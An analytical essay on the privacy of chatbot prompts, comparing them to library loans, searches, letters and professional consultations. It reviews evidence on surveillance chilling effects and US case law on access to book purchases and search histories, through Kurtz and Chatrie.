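### Loan, search, letter or consultation

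A *library loan* is the natural model for a factual question, because the user could usually have learned the answer from a book without leaving a lasting record. If a prompt is like a loan, the provider may decline to supply some material, as a library does with an internet filter, but it should not keep a list of who asked for what. The model fits poorly when the user asks the AI to make something. It also doesn't allow for checking patterns over time, since libraries delete the records that such a check would need.

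A *search query* resembles a prompt more closely. The user types words into a box, and a company processes them and may keep them. But this similarity is better evidence of what companies can do than of what they should do. Nissenbaum observed that the default limits on personal information online seem to follow "the logic of technical possibility" rather than any social or ethical reasoning. People also use the same search box to look up train times and the signs of a miscarriage, and a provider that copied the search industry's habits would treat both queries as ordinary business data. Treating prompts like search queries would therefore permit extensive logging with little justification.

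Treating a prompt as a *letter* would give the user far more protection. In the United States, investigators generally need a warrant to open a sealed letter in the post, and a postal worker may not read it out of curiosity or even concern. On this model, a provider should not look at content at all. But while a carrier must leave a letter sealed, the addressee can read it, keep it for decades or take it to the police. The model therefore protects the user from the provider only if the chatbot is a channel and the provider a carrier. If the user is writing *to* the provider's system, the provider is the addressee and can do nearly anything with the message. The model seems to fit best when the real addressee is a third person, as when a user asks for help with the grammar of a letter to her sister.

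The fourth model is a *request to a professional*, such as a doctor, a lawyer or an accountant. It accounts for everything about prompting that fits the library comparison poorly. A professional responds to the particular client, has to understand the problem to help, and refuses to assist with a crime, yet confidentiality remains strict. Nissenbaum (2007) cited the confidentiality rules of law and medicine as examples of norms that depend on the setting. These rules typically have narrow exceptions, and in many places a therapist may, or must, act on a patient's serious threat to kill someone.

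If a prompt is like a consultation, the provider may examine it closely, keep notes that help the user, and alert others in an emergency. In return, it would have to take on duties that chatbot companies have mostly not accepted. A doctor may not use a patient's confession to sell him something, and a licensing board can end her career if she does. A provider that claimed a doctor's freedom to look, without comparable duties or anyone to enforce them, would be applying the comparison selectively. Some people have proposed a legal privilege for AI conversations, like the one for talks with a lawyer, which would supply some of the missing safeguards.

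The models lead to different rules for each stage of monitoring:

| If a prompt is like | Automated scoring | Stored record | Reading by staff | Telling the police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A library loan | Acceptable if it works without names, like a filter | Deleted once the exchange is over | Only when the user asks for help | Normally only under legal process |
| A search query | Routine | Kept for as long as the business finds it useful | Acceptable for running and improving the service | Mostly under legal process |
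| A letter, with the provider as carrier | None of the content | Only what delivery requires | None | Only under a warrant |
| A request to a professional | Acceptable for helping the user and refusing to help with crimes | Confidential notes, kept for the user's benefit | Only by those involved in the case | On the professional's own initiative if there is a serious threat |

No single row applies to every use of a general-purpose chatbot. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) make a related point about tools that hide sensitive details from the provider before a prompt leaves the user's control. Designers of older machine-learning systems knew what each system was for and could choose privacy protections to match, but people now use the same language model to correct grammar and discuss medical symptoms. Even so,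 Ganesh and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the 31 papers they reviewed proposed methods meant for every use, and all eleven publicly available tools they examined were for general chatbot use.

They illustrate the problem with imaginary users. Sasha summarises confidential documents at work and needs strong privacy protection and high accuracy. Tao, who is not a native English speaker, wants help with casual emails and cares more about speed, though he would rather not reveal identifying details unnecessarily. A tool designed for one will serve the other poorly. Misuse monitoring has the same difficulty, since a privacy rule strict enough for a prompt containing a confession would be excessive for a request for a recipe.

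To apply the right privacy norm to each prompt, a provider's software would first have to examine the prompt to work out whether the user was confessing something, doing research or asking for help with cooking. A more context-sensitive privacy rule may therefore require closer inspection. Ganesh and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, building separate applications for particular purposes, which would avoid some of this inspection. A clinic's chatbot, for example, can follow medical norms from the start because its purpose is known, but this doesn't help someone who asks ChatGPT about everything.

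For general chatbots, the professional model is the best starting point for requests to make or do something, and the library model for questions of fact. Under both models, staff may not browse conversations out of curiosity, and outsiders need a strong reason to get the record. The models differ mainly on whether the provider may keep notes and act on a danger it notices. The case for allowing this is good when a user is seeking help with violence, but weak when the user has only asked how something works.

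### If only a machine reads it

All these models rest on the assumption that software affects a person's privacy when it scores a prompt. Some critics deny this. In the Washington Post in 2005, Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended using computers to sift communications for intelligence. He argued that a computer is not a sentient being and so cannot invade anyone's privacy. He added that the sifting protects people, because it keeps humans from reading most of their data.

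Scanning by software avoids some of the harms of reading by people. Staff might gossip about the prompts they read or recognise a neighbour's name, and users might feel embarrassed to have a person read theirs. E-mail users have let spam filters scan their messages for decades with little distress. If a provider must look for murder plots among the prompts of a billion people, it is surely better for software to discard nearly all of them than for staff to sample them at random.

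American law also gives the critics some support. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that police did not conduct a search when a drug dog sniffed the outside of a car during a lawful traffic stop, because the sniff could reveal only something that nobody has a right to possess. Hash-matching for known images of child sexual abuse is a close parallel, because when it works properly it reveals nothing about a user who has no such images. Classifiers that score text are different. They also react to lawful questions, so the novelist's score is a new fact about her even though she has done nothing wrong.

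The main reply to Posner is that the harm lies in what a company can do with the score. Software can use it to give the user a worse answer, close her account, or send her conversation to a reviewer who may report her. Richards's point about the watcher's power applies whether the provider learned of her interest in poisons from an employee or from the score. The chilling effect does not depend on a human reader either, because a user who believes that certain words can get her banned has a reason to avoid them even if a program makes the decision.

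The technology has also changed since Posner wrote. He had in mind computers that searched for names, addresses and phone numbers. Providers now use language models that can summarise months of conversation and assess what a user probably intends. If a model writes that a woman seems to be planning to leave her husband, an employee who reads that sentence learns something very private without opening any of her messages.

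Posner's argument is strongest when scoring has small consequences. A program that checks a prompt, declines to answer it and keeps nothing does roughly what a library's filter does, and that doesn't seem like a serious invasion of privacy. Scoring is harder to call harmless once the score stays attached to an account or can trigger a report. Keeping people out of the process doesn't necessarily help the novelist either, since a program that closes accounts above a fixed score would close hers without anyone having read her book.

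## Do people ask less when they think they are watched?

The argument for intellectual privacy rests on the claim that watching people deters them from lawful reading and questions. This claim is hard to test, because a question that somebody decides not to ask usually leaves no trace. In 1978 Frederick Schauer, a law professor who wrote an early account of chilling effects, admitted that the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable" (recounted in Penney 2016, *Chilling Effects*). In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to government surveillance partly because it found the challengers' fears too speculative.

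Four months later, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a program for collecting users' data from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and other companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, but now the public knew about it, so researchers could compare what people looked up before and after June 2013.

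### Wikipedia and Google after Snowden

Penney counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. He took the subjects from the terrorism section of a keyword list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the lines.

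Views of the terrorism articles fell by about 995,000 in June 2013, more than 30% of May's total. Surveillance probably caused a much smaller drop. Two wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas, and without that article the drop was just under 25%. English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its views that June, so the decline specific to the terrorism articles was roughly 10%.

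Penney also looked at articles that should not have worried readers. Views of articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and port authorities, fell by only 2%. Articles about domestic security agencies are a closer match to the terrorism articles. After he removed two security agency articles with extreme months, views of the rest fell by about 19%, compared with 26% for the 30 terrorism articles in the comparison. When he corrected for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the last, the figures became 7% and 25%. The extra fall in reading about terrorism was therefore 7 or 18 percentage points, depending on the statistical method.

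The decline may have other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to articles on terrorism, so part of the later decline may be fading interest. Penney also counted page views rather than people, and could not see whether readers found the same material elsewhere. Any fear of being watched also did not stop people from opening the Hamas article 1.2 million times in July 2014, more than a year after the disclosures, compared with about 72,000 times in an ordinary month.

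Google searches show a similar pattern. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Marthews and Tucker tracked searches for 282 terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Some terms came from the Homeland Security list, some were potentially embarrassing, and others were simply popular. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government, a friend or someone else. After the disclosures, searches fell by roughly 10% for terms rated above average for trouble with the government. The same comparison for June 2012 showed no such fall, so the time of year is unlikely to explain it.

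However, a search term could count as "above-average" trouble without being rated very troublesome. The Homeland Security terms, which included "agriculture", averaged 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Google also provides an index of each term's popularity, not a count of searches, so the number of searches that disappeared is unknown. The findings also changed between drafts. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) describes an early version with a slight decline in the United States and none elsewhere, while the 2015 version reports significant falls abroad.

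Some searchers may have switched to another search engine. DuckDuckGo, which advertises its privacy, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. That is too little to affect searches in general, but if people used it mainly for sensitive subjects, it could account for some of the missing searches on those subjects.

In a Pew Research Center poll covered by Techlicious, 17% of adults said they had changed how they search the internet in response to possible government surveillance. But someone who had cleared their browser history just once could have answered yes.

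### Experiments that tell people about a watcher

The Snowden studies cannot separate the effect of the disclosures from the effects of everything else that happened in 2013. Researchers can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they tell some participants, chosen at random, that someone is watching. Penney tried a hypothetical version, asking 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each terrorism topic if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He considers this noteworthy because it was higher than the other ratings, but it is below the scale's midpoint of 3.

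*Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in one social media study changed what they posted after researchers told them their data was being observed. But people write posts for an audience, and they may be more or less sensitive to observation when they ask a question they expect nobody to read.

The closest experiment with chatbots concerns whether the chatbot will remember the conversation. In Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel's *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), people talked to a chatbot in two sessions over two days. The chatbot introduced itself to one group as a friendly stranger that would forget the conversation, and to the other as a companion that would remember it. One session covered loneliness and lost relationships, and the other covered hobbies and favourite books.

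Participants who began with the emotional questions felt more comfortable with the forgetful stranger. Among those who began with hobbies, the difference in comfort was not significant, and they enjoyed the companion more. Being remembered seems to bother people less after some harmless conversation. However, the experiment changed the chatbot's personality along with its memory, and comfort is not the same as willingness to ask. The researchers also logged every message in both groups, so participants were responding to what the chatbot told them about its memory, not to whether their messages were actually kept.

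The small study *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) tested something closer to a warning, a privacy panel built into a chatbot. Seven participants reported becoming more cautious, and one had started removing or faking private details before sending prompts. The panel drew attention to personal data rather than to monitoring for misuse, and taking part in a privacy study could by itself make people cautious.

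No researcher appears to have published an experiment that tells chatbot users about misuse monitoring, such as classifiers, human review or police referrals, and then measures whether they ask fewer questions. A provider could run one fairly easily by randomly assigning users to see different accurate notices and having software count each group's questions about, say, drugs, abortion or extremism, without anyone reading them.

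### What chatbot users hold back

No one has run that experiment yet, so the best evidence comes from surveys and interviews. These suggest that users change how and where they ask at least as often as they stop asking about a subject.

Many people leave identifying details out of their prompts. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) is based on interviews with 21 people who discussed their mental health with general-purpose chatbots. Ten took precautions, mostly by making their prompts less personal. One kept hers "super anonymous" so that the chatbot could not build up a "dossier" on her. People who took such steps felt far more comfortable sharing emotions and so were more open about their problems. In a survey by ChatOn, a chatbot company, more than half of users avoided sharing sensitive personal details and 36% avoided discussing work, according to BetaNews'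 *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources*.

Leaving a name out of a question does little harm, but a missing fact can make the answer dangerous. For example, a patient who asks about a painkiller without mentioning her antidepressant may get an answer that is wrong for her. Counting the questions people ask would not detect this harm.

Other users move to a different service. Several people interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) chose Claude over ChatGPT because of the privacy protections Anthropic stated at the time, and one used Claude almost exclusively for mental health. Others used temporary chats or a service that did not require an account. Researchers who looked only at ChatGPT would wrongly conclude that nobody had asked the questions these users took elsewhere.

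The clearest reports of self-censorship come from people who share an AI account. Song and colleagues surveyed 245 such users in Korea and interviewed 36 people. On a shared account, each user can usually open the others' chats. One interviewee wrote more politely because of this. Another decided against asking for a fortune reading, which would have revealed a birthdate. Some deleted their chats, and others polished their questions to impress whoever might look.

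These users were worried about the people they shared accounts with. One, who disliked leaving logs, used a separate free account for personal matters. The provider holds those conversations too, so the separate account hid them only from the people sharing the other one. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, social media and online university communities, so the interviews show how self-censorship happens but not how common it is among chatbot users.

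### Why growing use does not settle the matter

A defender of monitoring could reply that chatbot users hardly seem frightened. Half of American adults now use chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo sells privacy services and has a reason to publicise such figures, but independent researchers found similar openness. In Tran, Lu and colleagues' *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, but 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances.

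Some people even say more than they would want to on reflection. *Disclose with Care* (2026) reports an experiment in which 188 people discussed a sensitive topic with an interviewing chatbot. Participants often overshared, and those who could edit their transcripts afterwards with an AI's help disclosed less identifying information.

This is good evidence that monitoring has not silenced people. It is weaker evidence that monitoring has no effect, because many users may not know about it. Of the 21 people who discussed their mental health, 13 never read privacy policies, and one believed that "no one's really using" the information. A survey published by KEYT suggests that knowing could make a difference. 51% of AI users expected that knowing their chats could become evidence would make them much more willing to take a legal question to a human lawyer. But people are poor at predicting their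 own behaviour, and a human lawyer costs far more than a chatbot.

Ignorance is also only part of the explanation. Tran's respondents generally doubted that their chats would stay private but used ChatGPT anyway. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey about chatbots in group chats, in which even users who were highly aware of what the bots could see typically kept using them because they were useful. Some of this is resignation rather than comfort with being watched. Eleven of the people who discussed their mental health took no precautions, and five of those were convinced that trying to protect themselves was pointless.

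Sensitive questions are also a tiny share of the total. English Wikipedia had roughly ten billion page views a month in mid-2013, judging by Penney's figures. Even his largest estimate of the loss, just under a million views, was about one view in 10,000. Wikipedia's overall growth could easily hide a loss that small. The same could happen with chatbots if millions of new users asked for recipes while a few thousand existing ones stopped asking about abortion.

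A small number of users also accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content in the more than 3 million conversations that Phang, Lampe and colleagues analysed in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). If those few people carried on as before, the total amount of emotional content would stay high even after many others had become guarded.

The comparison with doctors and friends can mislead as well. One respondent to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) was more open with AI because other people might be judgmental. That person may well prefer a monitored chatbot to a friend and still ask it less than they would if it were not monitored.

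### How large is the effect, and whom do people fear?

The evidence suggests that heavily publicised government surveillance reduces lawful reading and searching on subjects that people think could get them into trouble, perhaps by 5% to 15%. It is unclear how long the effect lasted. Because neither study followed individuals, a 10% fall could mean that one reader in ten gave up a subject entirely or that everyone read slightly less about it. The first would be much worse for the people affected. There is no comparable figure for chatbots.

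It is also hard to separate the effect of being watched from the effect of fearing the state. In the United States, Marthews and Tucker found a fall in searches that might cause trouble with the government, but no significant fall in those that might cause trouble with a friend, which suggests fear of the state. In the other ten countries, searches of both kinds fell. Someone in Brazil who looks up an embarrassing illness has little reason to fear the American government, so a general dislike of being watched, or distrust of Google, may explain part of that fall.

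Chatbot users don't single out the state in the same way. Tran and colleagues showed each respondent 30 imaginary uses of their ChatGPT conversations, with randomly varied details. Naming a government agency instead of a hospital as the recipient made no detectable difference to how appropriate people thought the use was, and neither did saying the purpose was to fight terrorism. Collecting the data without telling the user lowered the rating by about 4 points out of 100, compared with asking for consent. But these were opinions about imaginary cases, and the survey covered only people who still use ChatGPT, so it missed anyone who had already stopped using it out of fear.

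The studies suggest that people hold back mainly when they can picture a particular reader who might judge or punish them, such as an NSA analyst or a sister who shares their account. An automated check seems less likely to deter people if it leaves no record and nobody learns the result. A news story about police questioning a novelist over her research could deter far more people, including many whose conversations no employee would have opened. Both predictions go beyond the evidence, since nobody has tested them on chatbot users.

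## When have courts let investigators see book purchases and search histories?

American judges have usually refused to let investigators find out what a customer had bought from a bookseller. They have been more willing to let police use search histories, even when police asked Google to identify everyone who had looked up a particular address. The search cases involved far more serious crimes and different legal arguments. Booksellers mostly invoked freedom of speech, while defendants identified through their searches relied mainly on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures.

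The US Supreme Court has never decided whether police may see a customer's book purchases, but three of its older cases protect reading in other ways. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the head of a political group had refused to tell a House committee who bought the group's books in bulk. The Court upheld the reversal of his conviction on the narrow ground that the committee had exceeded its authority. Justice William O. Douglas went further, warning that once government can demand buyers' names, "fear will take the place of freedom". In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that required people to tell the government they wanted "communist political propaganda" from abroad before the post office would deliver it. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police looking for evidence of illegal betting found obscene films in a man's home, and the Court held that a state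 could not punish him merely for having them there.

### The bookshops

In 1998 Kenneth Starr, the independent counsel investigating President Clinton, subpoenaed two Washington bookshops for records of Monica Lewinsky's purchases. In the case, known as *Kramerbooks* after one of the shops, Judge Norma Holloway Johnson ruled that Starr had to show a compelling need for the information and a sufficient connection between it and his investigation. She never had to decide whether he had done so, because Lewinsky agreed to provide the information herself.

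Four years later, the Colorado Supreme Court set out a fuller test in *Tattered Cover, Inc. v. City of Thornton* (2002). In March 2000, police and a federal drug agent were watching a trailer home in Adams County. They found an empty envelope in its rubbish from the Tattered Cover, a Denver bookshop, addressed to one of four people they thought lived there. The label gave an invoice number but no titles. The next day they searched the trailer and found a methamphetamine laboratory in the main bedroom, along with two new-looking manuals on making drugs. The manuals seemed to fit the envelope, and the shop sold both. Police thought that if the man named on the envelope had ordered them, the bedroom and the laboratory were probably his.

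They first sent the shop an administrative subpoena for that order and every other order he had ever placed. Such subpoenas had no legal force but usually worked. The owner, Joyce Meskis, refused to comply. Several local prosecutors would not approve a search warrant, so the lead officer found one in Denver who would. He arrived at the shop with five other officers and a warrant for the invoice and a month of the man's other purchases. A Denver prosecutor persuaded them to wait while the shop went to court. The trial judge allowed the police to obtain the invoice but not the other purchases, and the state supreme court then blocked access to the invoice too.

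Under its test, police who want a customer's records from a bookshop that is not itself a suspect must satisfy several conditions:

1. **A hearing.** The shop can argue against the warrant before a judge, before any search. Police normally get warrants without telling the other side, because a suspect might destroy the evidence, but an innocent bookseller has no such motive.
2. **A compelling need for the particular record.** Investigating a serious crime is not enough, since almost every investigation would qualify.
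3. **No reasonable alternative.** Police must first exhaust other ways of learning the same thing.
4. **A narrow request.** The judge considers each item separately, and an overly broad request fails.
5. **A favourable balance.** The need must outweigh the harm to readers, which is usually smaller when police do not care what the book says.

The court illustrated the last condition with a hypothetical baseball book, found near a drug laboratory with the shop's price sticker on it. Police asking who bought the book would be trying to place a person at the scene, so baseball fans would have little reason to worry about buying such books.

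The city said the invoice would help prove that the man ran the laboratory knowingly. The court replied that nobody sets up a working drug laboratory by accident. The city also wanted to show that the bedroom was his, but there was no sign that police had compared his fingerprints with those on the laboratory glassware or asked neighbours whose bedroom it was. Finally, the city argued that buying the manuals connected him to the crime. The court considered this argument the most dangerous, because he might have bought them out of curiosity or for a friend. It later emerged that the envelope had held a book on Japanese calligraphy, not the manuals.

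Prompts would rarely qualify for the gentler treatment that the baseball book gets, because police will usually want to know what someone asked the chatbot. They might occasionally want the records only to show that someone was at his desk at a particular time.

The ruling also has a limited reach because the judges based their test on Colorado's constitution. They acknowledged that federal law might give bookshops no more protection than *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) did. In that case, the US Supreme Court allowed police to search a student newspaper's offices for photographs, so long as the warrant met the usual requirements with "scrupulous exactitude". The *American Journalism Review*'s column *First Amendment Watch* notes that the Colorado judges went further than Johnson had in the Lewinsky case. *A Fundamental Right to Read* (Robertson, 2011) describes courts as taking different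 approaches to identifying a right to read.

Hodes, a lawyer writing for FindLaw, quotes a critic of special treatment for bookshops, who could not see how a bookshop differs from a telephone company or a bank. The objection is reasonable, because a list of calls to a clinic or payments to a church can reveal as much as a receipt for a novel. But this could equally be a reason to protect phone and bank records better.

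### Amazon's customers

Federal judges nevertheless used the First Amendment to protect book buyers in two cases involving Amazon. In the first, prosecutors in Wisconsin suspected a man of evading tax on used books he sold through the site. His customers were not suspects, but prosecutors wanted to interview them as witnesses, and a grand jury subpoenaed Amazon for their names. Amazon supplied the sales records but withheld the buyers' identities, even after the government reduced its request from thousands of people to 120.

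In 2007, Magistrate Judge Stephen Crocker sided largely with Amazon. He accepted that the prosecutors had a proper purpose, but worried that news of the subpoena "would frost keyboards across America". He proposed that Amazon write to a selection of customers and let them volunteer. The prosecutors dropped the subpoena, reportedly because they found buyers' names on one of the seller's own computers.

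*Amazon v. Lay* (2010) began when North Carolina's revenue department, during a tax audit, asked Amazon for all information about its sales to customers in the state since 2003. Amazon sent details of nearly 50 million purchases, including product numbers that anyone could use to look up the titles, but left out customers' names. When the department asked for the names too, Amazon sued, and some customers joined the case with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

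The department said it didn't need the titles, which weakened its position. Judge Marsha Pechman ruled that demanding the names violated the First Amendment while the department still held the detailed purchase records. A tax collector could have a list of buyers or a list of books, but could not combine them without a good reason. Separating identity from content is much harder with prompts, because people put their names, employers and symptoms in the text itself.

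### The video and book statutes

Two statutes give readers and viewers similar protection without requiring them to win a constitutional argument. While the Senate was considering Robert Bork for the Supreme Court, a Washington newspaper published a list of films his family had rented. Congress then passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988. An early version also covered library records, but Congress dropped that part. California's Reader Privacy Act of 2011 covers businesses that sell or lend books, including online ones.

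| | Video Privacy Protection Act | California Reader Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses that rent, sell or deliver prerecorded videos or similar material | Commercial services whose primary purpose is providing books to buy, borrow or read |
| Disclosure to police | A warrant, a grand jury subpoena or a court order. For a court order, police must show probable cause to believe the records are relevant, and notify the customer | A court order, after a judge finds probable cause, a compelling interest and no less intrusive way to get the information |
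| Disclosure in a civil lawsuit | A court order, after a showing of compelling need that nothing else can meet | A court order, after a showing of compelling interest and no less intrusive means |
| Chance to object | The customer in a civil case | The business, and normally the reader |
| Emergencies | No exception | An exception for imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Old records | The business must destroy them within a year of no longer needing them | No deadline |

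The California law is close to the *Tattered Cover* test but adds an emergency exception. The video law is weaker against police, since a grand jury subpoena is enough to get records, but it also sets a deadline for destroying them, after which they can't be disclosed whatever a court decides.

Neither statute is likely to cover an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, because a typed question about poisons is not a request for a prerecorded video and providing books is not ChatGPT's primary purpose. The laws could apply in some cases, such as when a streaming service's AI assistant records which film a customer asked it to play, or an online bookshop's assistant records which books she opened. If a novelist buys a toxicology handbook from a Californian e-book shop, California's statute would protect the purchase, but probably not the questions she asks a general chatbot for her novel. This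 difference seems hard to defend, because her questions reveal more than the purchase record does.

### What a list of searches gives away

In 2005 the Justice Department subpoenaed several search companies while defending a federal law meant to keep sexual material on the web away from children. It wanted data for a study of how well filters worked. AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft supplied data, but Google refused. The department had asked Google for every web address in its index and every query its users had entered over two months. By the time the dispute reached a judge, it had narrowed the request to 50,000 addresses and 5,000 queries, with no names attached.

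In March 2006, Judge James Ware ruled in *Gonzales v. Google* that Google had to hand over the addresses but not the queries, because the queries would add little to the study and Google could lose its users' trust by disclosing them. He also raised his own concern that a query can identify its author even without the account name, because people search for their own names, sometimes alongside something they would never want known. Ware decided the case under the ordinary rules for demanding evidence in civil lawsuits and did not rule that users had a constitutional right to keep their searches private.

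AOL accidentally demonstrated the problem that August, when its research staff posted about 20 million queries from some 650,000 users online for academics to study. The staff had replaced each account name with a number, but they used the same number for all of a user's queries, so anyone could read three months of one person's searches in order.

Two New York Times reporters identified user 4417749 within days. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision, and for several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters used these searches to find Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers, including "numb fingers" and "60 single men". She had made some of the medical searches for friends, so it would have been wrong to treat them all as signs of her own health problems. AOL withdrew the file after a few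 days, but other people had already copied it.

Another user had searched for "how to kill your wife", which drew a lot of attention online, although nothing in the log showed why the user had typed it.

### Information given to a business

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, so police can obtain it without a warrant unless a statute requires one. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank, and the Court held that he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a man had dialled, because he had given them to the telephone company.

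This reasoning easily applies to search queries, because the user types the words and sends them to a company that needs them to produce an answer. If courts considered nothing else, the Constitution would protect a person's searches no more than it protects his bank deposit slips.

The Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that they were far more revealing than a list of dialed numbers, and that the suspect had not shared them in any ordinary sense, because a phone produces them whenever it connects to the network and people can hardly manage without one. The Court left lower courts to decide which other records were distinctive enough to be exempt from the doctrine.

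Search histories are at least as revealing as locations. A phone's location can show that someone visited a clinic, while her searches may show what she feared beforehand. But it is harder to argue that people share searches involuntarily than with location data, because typing a question is a deliberate act.

### Asking Google who searched

With a keyword warrant, police ask a search company to identify everyone who searched for certain words during a set period. WHYY's *Police are finding suspects based on their online searches* describes these warrants as working backwards; police normally start with a suspect and look for evidence about him. The Iowa cattle investigators had tried the same approach with library records, asking who had borrowed the books on a list. The *Tattered Cover* judges imagined police asking a bookshop for every purchase of *The Anarchist's Cookbook*, and thought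 a judge might properly allow this in some circumstances and forbid it completely in others.

Twenty-one years later, a keyword warrant came before the same court. In August 2020, someone set fire to a house in Denver and killed five members of a Senegalese family. Police could not identify the three masked figures recorded by cameras. Investigators suspected that the attackers had looked up the address, so they obtained a warrant requiring Google to produce searches for it from the fifteen days before the fire. Google returned results from eight accounts without naming the users. Police narrowed the list and used further warrants to identify users, which led them to three teenagers. One of them, Gavin Seymour, asked the courts to exclude the evidence.

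In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the state's constitution protects the privacy of a person's search history, even if it is linked only to an internet address. It also held that users have a property-like interest in their search history, so copying it is a seizure. But the court let prosecutors use the evidence. It assumed, without deciding, that the warrant was defective because police had no grounds to suspect any particular account holder, then applied the good-faith exception, which allows evidence from a defective warrant if officers reasonably relied on it. Two justices dissented. The majority said it was making "no broad proclamation" about keyword warrants. Seymour later pleaded guilty.

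*Commonwealth v. Kurtz* was only the second case of its kind to reach a state's highest court, according to the digital rights group EFF. In July 2016 a man abducted a Pennsylvania woman from her home while her husband was working a night shift, and raped her. State police had no suspect, and that September they obtained a warrant for Google searches for her name, image or address during the week before the attack. Google's records showed that someone had looked up her address a few hours before the attack, and the searcher's IP address led police to John Kurtz, who worked with her husband. His DNA matched, and he confessed to this attack and others.

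The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld his conviction on 16 December 2025, but no majority agreed on whether users have a right to privacy in their searches. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (2025), three of the seven justices found no such right under either the federal or the state constitution. A fourth said she would agree with them if she had to decide. In the lead opinion, Justice David Wecht emphasised that Google had told its users about its data collection. Donohue (2025) dissented, rejecting the view that people who use Google's search engine cannot reasonably expect privacy.

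In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz*, Chief Justice Todd (2025) considered only whether police had good enough grounds for their warrant. She did not address the privacy question, because police had obtained a warrant and state law appeared to require one anyway. She thought the grounds were good enough because the house was remote, the husband was away, and the attack seemed planned. Since nearly everyone uses Google, she reasoned, the attacker had probably used it to research the victim.

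The affidavit weakens that reasoning, because the officer wrote in it that the attacker was "very familiar" with the victim and had probably followed her home. A man who has followed someone home does not need to look up her address. According to Todd, EFF and two groups of defence lawyers made a similar objection, comparing the warrant to permission to search every house in part of a town in case one held something useful. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) also supported Kurtz, and organisations including the Association of Research Libraries and the Freedom to Read Foundation joined it.

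Prosecutors could reply that the request was narrow in practice. Very few people look up a particular private individual's address in a given week, and most of those who do are presumably friends, relatives and delivery drivers. A warrant for searches about a subject would be much broader. Investigators of the 2018 bombings in Austin, Texas, reportedly sought the users behind searches for terms such as "pipe bomb", which students, journalists and frightened residents might all have typed. Todd's argument that people planning crimes use Google would support both requests equally, so protecting innocent people depends mostly on which search terms the warrant covers.

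### After *Chatrie*

Six months after *Kurtz*, the U.S. Supreme Court returned to the third-party doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The case concerned a geofence warrant, which is a warrant for a company's records of whose phones were near a certain place at a certain time. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police asked Google for location data from phones within 150 metres of the building. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

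On 29 June 2026, six justices held that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, rejected the argument that he had given up his privacy by turning on Google's Location History. She reasoned that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires choosing an app or service, and that they do not lose their protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared the location records to e-mails, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

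Searching is surely one of those ordinary things. But the Court's holding concerns location data, and Kagan did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Google searches or Amazon purchases. He thought the third-party doctrine still covered such records, but feared that the majority's reasoning would eventually be extended to them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the sixth vote, would protect data that belongs to the user as property, and cited *Seymour* among his examples. Kagan's reasoning and Gorsuch's both favour protecting search histories, so the Court would probably do so if asked. Her emphasis on phones leaves it unclear whether the same question typed on a desktop computer would have equal protection, though it would be strange if it had less.

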